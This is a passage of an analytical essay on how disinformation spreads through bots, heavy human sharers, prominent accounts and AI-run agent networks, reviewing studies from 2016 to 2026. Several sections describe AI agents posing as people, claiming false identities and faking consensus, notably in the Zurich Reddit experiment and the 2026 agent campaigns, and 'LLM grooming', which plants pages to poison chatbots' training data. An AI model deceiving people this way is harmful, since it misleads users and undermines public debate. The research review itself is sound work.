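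*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind on Twitter. Students at the Technical University of Denmark invented personas for 39 bots, with profile pictures, favourite sports teams and a supposed home in the San Francisco Bay Area. To gain followers, each bot followed 100 to 200 accounts a day that looked likely to follow back, then unfollowed those that didn't. Whenever a real user in the Bay Area followed one bot, the other bots tried to get that user to follow them too. The bots gained about 25,000 followers in total, many of whom followed several bots.

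In November and December 2014, the bots promoted eight hashtags that were new to Twitter. Most were cheerful or useful, such as #getyourflushot and #turkeyface, which invited people to paste a celebrity's face onto a turkey. One spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. Each bot tweeted twice about the hashtag, using text the students had written, then retweeted the other bots and any outsiders who joined in.

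The team wanted to know whether it matters how many different accounts a person hears something from. In the simplest model of contagion it doesn't. Every exposure has the same chance, ρ, of leading to a retweet, so after k exposures the probability of a retweet is

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k.

If ρ is 1%, ten exposures give a probability of about 9.6%, whether they come from ten accounts or from one account that tweets ten times. In the rival model, called complex contagion, only the number of different sources counts. The probability stays low for the first few sources and then rises quickly around a threshold:

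P = ρ_l + (ρ_h − ρ_l) / (1 + e^(−w(κ − κ₀))).

Here κ is the number of different accounts from which the person has seen the hashtag, κ₀ is the threshold, w sets how steep the rise is, and ρ_l and ρ_h are the lowest and highest probabilities.

The team couldn't tell which tweets a user had seen, so it tried a range of assumptions about the chance of seeing any one tweet. The complex model fitted better under all of them, though by a smaller margin when that chance was below 10%.

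If so, twenty accounts posting once each would help a campaign more than one account posting twenty times. An operator would also have a reason to make fake accounts retweet one another, because a person who follows only one of the bots can then see the same hashtag from three or four apparent strangers.

*Complex Contagions (2017)*, a review of research on this kind of spread, takes the experiment as evidence that bots can start the uptake of new hashtags. That seems right, because the hashtags didn't exist before the experiment and the bots can't have been sharing something already popular, as they may have been in the Indiana data.

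The evidence about the number of sources is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign how many bots each user would follow. Someone who follows back five strangers may be more willing to retweet in general than someone who follows back one. The experiment also had no human-run accounts pushing hashtags in the same way, so it can't show that bots are better than people at starting the spread of a hashtag. Its results may not apply to political influence campaigns either, since a picture of a turkey with a celebrity's face is easier to pass on than a false claim about an election.

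### A simulated campaign

Truong and colleagues used a simulation partly because an experiment that spread real disinformation would be unethical. Their model, SimSoM, uses a real network of 10,006 Twitter accounts from June 2017, in which each account follows about 180 others. The researchers chose accounts that shared a lot of news, including at least one link to a low-quality source, and left out likely bots. They then added about 500 fake accounts, equal to 5% of the original network.

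At each step, the model picks an account. Half the time the account posts something new, and otherwise it reshares one of the 15 latest messages in its feed. The chance that it picks message m is

P(m) = a_m e_m r_m / Σ a_j e_j r_j,

where a is the message's appeal, e is how many times the accounts it follows have shared the message, r is how recent the message is, and the sum covers everything in the feed. Each message also has a quality between 0 and 1, which users can't see. Fake accounts post only messages of quality 0.

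Truong and colleagues tested three things that an operator could do and measured the average quality of what real users had in their feeds, compared with a network that had no fake accounts:

| Tactic | Setting | Average quality, compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration: getting real users to follow fake accounts | 10% chance that a user follows any given fake account | Less than half |
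| Flooding: sharing each message many times | 64 times | Below 70% |
| Deception: making messages more appealing | Every fake message has the maximum appeal | About 70% |
| All three together | As above | 30% |

Infiltration did the most harm, and resharing by real users was a large part of the reason. With 500 fake accounts and a 10% chance of following each one, the average user follows about 50 of them and 180 real accounts, so about a fifth of the accounts supplying the feed are fake. If real users had reshared none of the fake accounts' material, quality should also have fallen by roughly a fifth, but it fell by more than half.

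Fifty fake accounts per person is a lot, however. The researchers tested flooding and deception with only about five per person, so the ranking of the tactics partly reflects the difference in the number of fake accounts.

Truong and colleagues suggest that novelty, the MIT team's explanation for why false news goes viral, may not be the main reason, because even maximum appeal did less damage than infiltration. In a December 2023 draft, they described this finding as apparently at odds with the MIT explanation. The published paper is more conciliatory and notes that appeal did make low-quality cascades bigger, in line with that explanation.

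The model isn't well suited to settling the question in any case. Its real users are designed to post mostly high-quality messages, so nearly all the worst material comes from fake accounts. The model can show how far bots could spread falsehoods, but it is little help in estimating how much falsehood people would spread without them. The fake accounts also never reshare what real users post, which excludes the case that Shao and colleagues thought the MIT study had neglected.

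In the simulation, average quality fell less when fake accounts won their followers mainly among users with large followings than when they won them at random, which goes against the idea that bots gain by pursuing famous users. The low-quality posts were concentrated in a few feeds, where each had less chance of being reshared, and most other users did not see them. The difference appeared only at high levels of infiltration, though. In the early draft by Lou and colleagues, which used an artificial network, targeting popular users was slightly more harmful than random targeting when bots had few followers. An operator who wants one story to spread widely may also not care about average quality, and a single reshare from a famous user could justify the 19 tweets.

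The researchers could also count views in the simulation, which outsiders can rarely do on a real platform. Among messages with between 10 and 1,000 reshares, ten times as many reshares brought roughly six times as many viewers for a fake account's message, but fewer than four times as many for a real user's. A study that counts only reshares could therefore understate how much further a fake account's most successful posts reach.

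Both the experiment and the simulation rely on people following fake accounts. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that feeds increasingly recommend posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and that this could change how well each tactic works. They also assumed simple contagion, the model that fitted worse in the Twitter experiment. If several sources persuade people more than a single source does, the simulation may underestimate the effect of a group of fake accounts that all push the same message.

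## The view that a few very active or prominent people carry it

In the invented example, 46 real people shared Dana's post, 42 of them only after the radio host reshared it. Without the host, the only real people to share it would have been Marek and two of his followers.

Some researchers think real campaigns often depend on a small group of real people who do most of the relaying, while most people share almost no propaganda. On this view, sorting accounts into people and bots misses the more important division between this small group and everyone else. Some members of the group matter because they post all day and others because they are well known, and the evidence for each comes from different studies.

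### Supersharers

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to US voter records to be sure they were studying real voters. They accepted a match only if the name was unique within its state in both datasets, which gave them 16,442 accounts. They counted the political links those accounts posted between August and early December 2016, including links to 300 websites that looked like news outlets but lacked normal editorial standards.

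Such sites accounted for 6.7% of the political links, and just 16 people, or 0.1% of the panel, posted 79.8% of the links to them. The median member of this group tweeted 71 times a day, compared with about once every ten days for the median panel member.

Sixteen people are weak evidence for a theory. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 664,391 registered voters and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. The paper calls them supersharers, meaning the few accounts responsible for a very large part of all sharing of false or low-credibility material. On average, each posted about 1,250 times as many of these links as the average member of the rest of the panel.

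The finding is interesting only because the group was so small, since some group will always account for 80% of anything. It took 11,199 people to account for 80% of political news from other sources, more than five times as many.

The supersharers averaged 2.8 links to fake news sites a day, out of about 16 political links. Their average age was 58, and 59% were women.

About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one of these supersharers, who supplied 24% of the fake news links available to the average follower from the accounts that person followed. The true reach of supersharers was probably much wider, because the panel covered only about 3% of adult American Twitter users and the count excludes supersharers outside it. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that 3.4% of Americans on Twitter followed an account run by Russia's 2016 campaign.

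### Were the supersharers bots?

Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many of their 16 supersharers were cyborgs, partly because some of the tweets seemed to come from apps. In their study of 2020, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues tested for automation in several ways, which they describe in their supplement.

They began with Botometer, the detector the Indiana team had used. From each group they were comparing, they sampled 100 accounts that scored 0.7 or more and read the tweets without knowing which group an account belonged to. They looked for signs of automation such as sudden bursts of posts, incoherent text or a lack of personal content. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of automation, at least 70% of the sampled supersharers should have looked automated, but only about 7% did.

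Supersharers also posted at much the same hours as everyone else, though with slightly longer sessions and shorter gaps between tweets. About 3.5% of them used an app that could post automatically, compared with almost 9% of the people who shared the most political news from other sources.

Supersharers differed most in how much they retweeted. Retweets made up 75% of the average supersharer's tweets, against 33% for the average panel member. The team could not rule out more sophisticated automation, but thought the simpler explanation was that people were pressing the retweet button repeatedly.

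That makes supersharers mainly relays. However, the study does not report whose posts they relayed. A retired person who retweets a bot forty times a day would fit both this view and the view that bots start the spread.

### What a panel of voters leaves out

Neither study can establish whether people share more than bots do, because both matched accounts to voter records, which excludes most foreign trolls and invented personas. Grinberg and colleagues also removed accounts that a detector scored as likely bots, then restored 15 of the heaviest users after checking them by hand and judging them all to be human. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that supersharers accounted for 80% of the fake news their panel shared, though they write at one point that it was 80% of the fake news "shared on the platform".

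The results also seem to conflict with the MIT study, in which people who spread false news were less active and had fewer followers than people who spread true news. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers counted different things. Someone who retweets 200 false stories adds 200 to a count of links but only one account to each story's cascade, so she barely affects the size of any cascade. A small group can therefore produce most of the total volume without being necessary for any particular story to go viral, and an operator with one story to spread may care more about that story's reach than about the total volume.

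Grinberg and colleagues set aside the heaviest sharers and consumers and estimated how often everyone else shared a link after it appeared in their feed. These people shared fake and real news at similar rates when the source suited their politics. The researchers suggest that fake news "may not be more viral than real news", which is hard to reconcile with the MIT team's 70% figure. However, they classified news by its publisher, while the MIT team assessed individual claims. In the 2020 study, only about a third of a sample of tweets linking to fake news sites led to a story whose main claim fact-checkers had found false.

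### Verified accounts during protests

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, looked at prominence instead of volume. They collected almost every tweet with a relevant hashtag from the Catalan independence referendum of 2017 (about 630,000 accounts) and the French Yellow Vest protests of 2018 (about 880,000 accounts). They used a classifier to sort the accounts into likely bots and people, then separated out the bot-like accounts with Twitter's verified badge, most of which belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures.

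To test whether any group got more retweets than expected for its size, the team randomly shuffled the labels among the accounts many times and compared the results with the real data. Verified accounts received far more retweets than expected by chance, and kept a large advantage after the team adjusted for follower counts. Unverified bots did only slightly better than ordinary people.

This agrees with the account-removal test in the Indiana study, where influential accounts mattered more than likely bots. The verified group made up less than 1% of accounts and received a far larger share of retweets than its size would suggest, but that share was still small. Most retweeting took place between ordinary people.

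The comparison between bots and people is less reliable. The classifier labelled about 40% of accounts as unverified bots, while detectors flagged 13% in the MIT data and 6% in the Indiana sample, so it may have misclassified many people as bots. The tweets were also about protests in general, not specifically about propaganda.

The badge itself may have helped posts spread. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* describes a study of the Chinese platform Weibo by Wang and colleagues, in which verification made people less likely to spread fake news because others could identify them. But a visible badge also made their posts more credible and drew enough extra engagement to outweigh that benefit. In 2017 and 2018, Twitter gave badges to accounts it considered of public interest. X now sells them, so a badge is much weaker evidence of prominence.

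### Who saw Russia's posts in 2016

Exposure to influence campaigns is also concentrated among relatively few people. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a survey of 1,496 Americans who agreed to share their Twitter account names. The team collected all 1.2 billion posts made by the accounts these people followed in the eight months before the 2016 election and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

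One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures to posts from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. By election day, retweets supplied 75 to 80% of exposures. This is good evidence that people relayed a foreign campaign's posts to one another, but weaker evidence that only a few people did so, because the study reports how concentrated exposure was among those who received the posts and gives no matching figure for those who passed them on.

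The team then compared respondents' opinions in April with their opinions just before the election, on eight issues including the proposed border wall. People with more exposure did not move closer to Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. A small study can easily miss an effect, so the team also calculated how large an effect it could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures, it ruled out effects larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

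The study estimated a vote shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favour. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Michigan and Pennsylvania by slightly less. Clinton would have won the election with those three states, so the study can't quite exclude an effect large enough to have changed the result.

The exposures are posts that could have appeared in someone's feed, and nobody knows which ones people read. They were also not randomly assigned. Because 15 people account for most of them, the results depend heavily on a few committed partisans. The campaign might have affected less committed voters differently if it had reached them. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

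### Volunteers and paid commentators

An operator doesn't need to hire people to spread a message if enough people already believe it. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, argue that research on bots and trolls leaves out uncoordinated participants who may not know they are part of a campaign. They describe disinformation as something that operators and online crowds produce together.

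The idea is older than social media. Soviet intelligence services often used journalists as "unwitting agents", a term that Starbird and colleagues take from Bittman, a disinformation officer who defected to the United States in 1968. A reporter would receive an anonymous tip that offered a scoop or fit what the reporter already believed. One sensational article was often enough to interest other outlets.

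Axios' *Human actors are changing the spread of disinformation* (2019) reported on a talk in which Starbird traced how disinformation campaigns changed across three cases, starting with Russia's in 2016. Axios compared the change to a switch from employees to volunteers. The volunteers believe what they share, and some create new messages.

This description of how campaigns work is plausible but difficult to test. Almost any pattern of sharing could be a collaboration between operators and believers, and a person repeating a planted claim looks the same in the data as a person who thought of it independently. Starbird and colleagues themselves say that distinguishing orchestrated from spontaneous activity is a persistent challenge.

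An influence campaign can recruit prominent people who don't know whom they are working for. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly putting nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that paid well-known American commentators to make videos. Several of the commentators said they had not known where the money came from. They already had audiences that trusted them, which a new fake account lacks.

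### A fake video of a real air strike

In June 2025, a government minister and several major news organisations shared an AI-made video that had appeared in a covert campaign. On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that posted about the attack as it happened.

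The strikes took place between 11:17 and 12:18 local time, according to Human Rights Watch. At 11:52, one of the accounts mentioned an explosion. At 12:05 another, @KarNiloufar, posted a video that seemed to show the prison's entrance blowing up. The earliest apparently genuine video of the damage that the researchers found on X appeared a minute later. The researchers concluded from the timing that the operators had prepared for the strikes, and that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran the network.

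Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted the six-second clip on his own X account. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD were among the outlets that featured or referred to it before deleting the footage. DW found that the gate in the clip matched a 2023 photograph, down to the missing tiles. The shrubs beside the gate were bare, although it was June. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, thought somebody had probably used AI to turn the old photograph into a video.

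In *Iran-Israel AI war propaganda is a warning to the world*, Alimardani and Gregory also discuss Saar's post, which they describe as part of an Israeli attempt to capitalise on the strike. But DW doesn't report where he got the clip. He was a relay if he came across it on X and believed it, but closer to being part of the campaign if another part of the government gave it to him. Either way, the news organisations were outside the campaign, so their use of the clip counts as a breakout. They may have found the clip without Saar's help, and they had some reason to believe it because the attack was real.

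The network did much worse with its next request. From 12:36 it urged residents to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assured them that the area was safe. Real users barely responded to these posts, except for one by @KarNiloufar, which got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. The network's own accounts reshared that post several times. The researchers found that the network failed to bring people to the prison.

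Counting reshares of @KarNiloufar's original post on X would miss much of the video's audience, because the count leaves out people who saw a clip on a newspaper's website or watched a new copy uploaded by a minister.

### Popularity that bots may have faked

Prominent people might share a story because it already looks popular, and bots can make it look that way. A minister or commentator who shared it would then be important to its spread, but bots would still have started that spread. The 19 tweets that one bot in the Indiana data sent to @realDonaldTrump may have had a similar purpose.

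Bovet and Makse (2018), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, give the objection some support. They used causal modelling on 30 million tweets linking to news outlets to estimate who influenced whom. With traditional centrist and left-leaning news, the top accounts largely influenced the activity of Clinton supporters. With fake news, the influence ran the other way, from Trump supporters to the top spreaders. Prominent spreaders of fake news therefore seem to have followed their audience. That audience was not necessarily automated, though, and a debate or scandal could have prompted both groups to tweet at slightly different times.

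González-Bailón and De Domenico came closer to testing the objection when they asked whether bots explained why some news outlets were more prominent on Twitter than their web audiences would suggest. More bots retweeted these outlets, but more people did too. Once the team divided the number of bots by the total number of retweeting accounts, the association disappeared. Bots do not seem to have favoured these outlets more than people did, although the test can't rule out that a few early bot retweets drew the people in.

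Fake followers can also make a politician look more popular. The bushfire paper cites Silva and Proksch, who found that radical-right politicians in the EU lost the most followers when Twitter purged bots in July 2018. Journalists may have given those politicians more attention because of the inflated numbers, but the drop in followers doesn't show that they did.

In some places the prominent accounts may be bots. *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* reports that, during Iran's 2021 presidential election, the most retweeted 1% of accounts in two opposing communities had average automation scores of 0.81 and 0.78 out of 1. Such scores are weak evidence unless someone checks the accounts by hand, because few of the high-scoring American supersharers looked automated when researchers read their tweets.

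None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve adding fake engagement to some posts at random, leaving others alone, and recording which ones prominent people shared.

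## The view that AI-run networks can do without human relays

A large enough network of AI-run accounts might not have to wait for ministers, heavy sharers or retired bus drivers to share a campaign's content, because it could produce by itself the agreement that human relays used to supply.

The fullest case for this view comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a preprint that *Science* published in 2026. The 22 authors include Menczer, of the Indiana study. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can take actions such as posting on their own) that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied words, adapt to responses as they come in, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. They argue that cost and slowness limit a human staff, as in Russia's 2016 campaign,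 and that AI could remove those limits.

They still expect some of the people who are deceived to share the material, which would spread it further. The stronger claim, that a network could manage without human relays, depends on whether false agreement can reach and convince people before anyone reshares anything.

### From cheap text to false agreement

The argument starts with the cost of writing. Older campaigns either paid people to write each message or reused the same text, and copies are easy to spot. A language model can word one complaint in a thousand ways for almost nothing. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. The paper also points out that experiments with cheap text don't establish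 what a whole campaign would cost. An operator still has to get accounts and stop the platforms from closing them.

Memory is supposed to make the accounts more convincing. Dana, the invented nurse, could mention her night shifts in March, make friends in a local parents' group, and still be working nights in September. But a consistent life story doesn't bring an audience, and a platform can instantly delete an account that took months to build. Personas are also weaker in languages with little training data. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect factual and cultural mistakes to expose some of them in African languages, although the same shortage of data weakens the software that detects them.

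Schroeder and colleagues also expect the accounts to coordinate without a script. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, using a simulated social network of 50 language-model users. The researchers told ten of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but not how to do it. The other 40 imitated real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the candidate. The ten directed 82% of their reshares to other campaign accounts, compared with about 18% if they had picked accounts at random. When the researchers told them who their teammates were, the figure rose to 96%. Letting them discuss tactics every five rounds made little further difference (94%).

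The agents worked out how to fake engagement on their own, but they were worse at seeming independent. Their posts scored 0.89 to 0.91 on a measure of similarity where 1 means identical, against about 0.62 for the simulated public, which consisted of language models rather than people. Some of this similarity is unavoidable when ten accounts promote one candidate, but it weakens the premise that every message will look unique. Closer coordination raised reshares by the simulated public from 0.75 to 1.19 per post, but it didn't make the audience any more varied.

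The remaining premise is that a swarm can learn. Its accounts could try out many versions of a message, see which ones people respond to and copy the winners, in what Schroeder and colleagues imagine as millions of small experiments. The arithmetic is unkind to a network with few viewers. A common rule of thumb for the number of views each version needs is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the average response rate and d is the difference between the two versions. To tell a version that 1% of viewers respond to from one that 1.2% respond to, a campaign needs about 43,000 views of each. Even telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,400. A network therefore has to reach a lot of people before it can learn much about how to reach them.

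If an AI-run network works as intended, people see what looks like a crowd of unrelated strangers who agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so the crowd can take the place of human relays.

One of their own predictions counts against this view. If AI-written posts flood the feeds, they expect users and ranking software to rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. A share from a minister or a radio host would then be more useful to a campaign than it is now. Real people also offer legal protection because, as Kunst and colleagues note, authorities can ban a botnet far more easily than they can regulate what verified citizens post. An operator with an excellent swarm might still prefer to spread its messages through real people's accounts.

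### The agent campaigns of 2026

Some operators have begun to use agents in roughly this way. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 2026) describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messages. All the campaigns used Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. An AI company can cut off a customer who misuses its chatbot, but it can't shut down a model running on someone else's computers.

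The people who described the campaigns to the Times also called them crude. The Iranian accounts posed as Americans living in major cities and had nearly 80,000 followers, according to the syndicated Times report, though some of those followers may also have been fake accounts. They tagged journalists and politicians in their comments, much as one bot had tagged @realDonaldTrump in 2016. If the tags were meant to draw responses or shares, the operators of one of the most automated campaigns so far still wanted people to relay its content.

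Investigators traced one of the Israeli campaigns to IntelEye, a firm in Tel Aviv. A US official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of a national election. The company says it was doing defensive research. According to The Jerusalem Post's article on the *NYT* investigation, co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, and Sellek said they were not very successful. He has an interest in playing the operation down, but if his figures are right, working accounts were much harder to get than text.

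In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. They count a network as a swarm only if its agents adapt to responses and divide the work with less human direction, as well as posting a lot of AI-written text from many accounts. The agents in the Times report ran every stage of a campaign, but it is unclear how far they changed tactics when the public ignored them. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, because people supply local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

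### Ranked feeds in place of resharing

If the marketing firm's fake engagement raises Dana's post in a ranked feed, strangers can see it without Marek or any other real person sharing it.

People still take part, but less visibly. Some of the strangers watch a video to the end, like it or argue underneath it, while others scroll past, and the software uses these reactions to decide whether to show the post to anyone else. Suppose the fake engagement wins 1,000 views from real people, and each view leads the software to grant m further views on average. The formula for the reshare rate then applies with views in place of shares, and the total is

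1,000/(1 − m).

That makes 1,250 views if m is 0.2 and 5,000 if it is 0.8. The firm paid for the first 1,000 views, but m depends largely on how real people react. Marek can help the post spread just by watching it, and a researcher who counts reshares would not record his contribution.

A ranked feed can therefore replace resharing more easily than it can replace human interest. Because X's software predicts each user's reactions, it won't necessarily predict that Marek will like a post just because twenty fake accounts did. Live reactions count heavily, which helps a campaign in the first few minutes, when most of them may be fake, but hurts it once bored strangers start scrolling past. An operator could keep buying engagement to make up for this, but would be paying for reach that a popular post gets for free.

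### Replies and private conversations

An AI-run account can also approach people one at a time, by replying to their posts or messaging them. Nobody needs to reshare a private conversation for it to work. Human trolls could always do this, but each can manage only a few conversations at once.

Language models are now very good at persuading people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them chat with either an AI or a human persuader, and asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

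AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had by then received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

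This creates a problem for a covert account, which has to pass for a person. An account posing as a nurse will make people suspicious if it answers every message within a second with 300 words. If the operator slows it down, the AI loses its advantage over the best humans, but each account can still argue roughly as well as a champion debater.

Most of the effect also wears off. Among people the team contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. To produce lasting change, a campaign might have to keep talking to the same people.

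An AI-run network would first have to get people to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include the cost of finding an audience. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but found the ordinary methods much easier to scale up. Their chatbots were only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Newer models are probably more persuasive, but better arguments don't make strangers more willing to start a conversation.

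Telling people that they are talking to an AI might not protect them much. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that presented itself as human and one that said it was an AI. Warnings look more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which randomly chosen participants saw a general warning before a language model tried to change their minds. The warning helped, but covert accounts don't display such warnings.

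### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written replies on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView who didn't know they were in an experiment. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who reconsiders awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

The researchers' software drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account that seemed to belong to a person then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. For some replies, another model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A researcher checked every comment, so the accounts were not fully autonomous.

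*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that 18% of the personalised replies earned a delta, compared with 17% of those that used only the text of the post, 9% of those from a model trained on past winning comments, and 3% for human commenters. Personalising replies by guessing who somebody was therefore added almost nothing to the success rate.

The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If the three groups were about the same size, about 70 of those 478 replies earned a delta. Even if every reply to a deleted post had failed, the rate would be nearly 7%, more than twice the human rate. The human rate also includes every hasty reply on the forum, so the team compared its accounts with experienced commenters who had already won at least 30 deltas. The personalised replies did better than about 98% of these commenters.

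Some of the success may have come from lying. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. The account claimed an identity, such as a profession or background, in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience, which no language model has, in 65%. The experiment is therefore a better guide to a dishonest campaign than a test with a truthful chatbot would be. The comments had a median length of 226 words, so these accounts could write nearly as much as the unrestricted AI in the British experiments without looking out of place. The Zurich team wrote that no user had voiced suspicion that AI was involved.

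The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after the posting had ended, and the moderators told the users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers dropped their plans to publish.

These replies worked without anyone resharing them, but the forum provided an audience. Its users ask strangers to argue with them, which few people do on Facebook. The numbers were also small. Over four months the accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is about 34 deltas a month, and a delta can mean that someone merely modified a view. An operator who skipped the checking could post far more, at least until the moderators noticed.

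### Agreement in a comment thread

Other people can read a public reply too. If Dana and a few of the firm's other accounts complain about their bills under a local newspaper's article, everyone who opens the comments sees what look like several residents agreeing.

The deception works by making one source look like many. Suppose a reader thinks a resident is twice as likely to complain if bills are going up as if they aren't. Six independent complaints should multiply the reader's odds that bills are going up by 2⁶, or 64. If one operator wrote all six and would have posted them whether or not bills were going up, they should leave the odds unchanged. Schroeder and colleagues worry about this loss of independence in particular, because the average judgement of a crowd is reliable only when its members judge separately.

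The Twitter experiment with 39 bots gives this some support because the number of different accounts seemed to matter, though the hashtags were mostly harmless. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, more than 80% of the sympathetic users who took up the campaign's hashtag did so after seeing ten posts or fewer, while opponents needed to see many more. False agreement may therefore be better at encouraging people who already lean towards a view than at persuading others.

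The newspaper attracted the audience. Comments under a minister's post or a popular video likewise reach people because somebody prominent attracted them. The campaign doesn't need that person to share anything, but it relies on them to draw an audience and can't control the topic.

Where many people are offline, a fake online consensus can reach them only if others pass it on. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Across 38 African countries, radio was the most widely used source of news. A fake consensus would first reach journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders, who might mistake it for public opinion and repeat it on air or by word of mouth. They would act as relays even if they never reshared a post, and their listeners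 would be even less likely to notice that the original posts were fake.

### Chatbots that repeat planted pages

A campaign can also try to get its claims into chatbots' answers, a practice called "LLM grooming". Its operators publish large numbers of web pages, hoping that an AI company will collect them as training data or that a chatbot will find them when it searches the web. A chatbot that repeats a planted claim spreads it much as a human relay would, and the person who asked may trust the chatbot more than a stranger on X.

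The usual example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. Schroeder and colleagues note that it duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, is awkward to use and has few human visitors. They infer that it is aimed mainly at the software that gathers text for language models. The inference is reasonable, but a badly made propaganda network that failed to attract readers would have much the same features.

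Planted text can affect a model in the laboratory. Kunst and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of a model's medical training text with misinformation made its answers more harmful. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe a study by Waight and others that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. Further training on such material could make open models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. Neither result shows that the Pravda network has succeeded.

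Direct tests of chatbots have produced conflicting results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found such claims in only about 5% of answers from four chatbots, and references to Pravda sites in 8%.

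The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard built its questions around falsehoods the network had already spread, and some questions imitated a user who wanted help with propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the references they found mainly to a shortage of reliable pages on a topic rather than to successful grooming. Companies have since replaced the chatbots in both tests, so neither percentage is a good estimate for current chatbots.

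If the shortage of other pages is what matters, obscure subjects are more vulnerable than famous ones. A chatbot can draw on thousands of reports about the war in Ukraine. But if a resident asks it whether buying back the city's pipes will double her bills, it might give her the water company's answer, because hardly anyone else has written about the question.

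## The view that reaching real people is still the hard part

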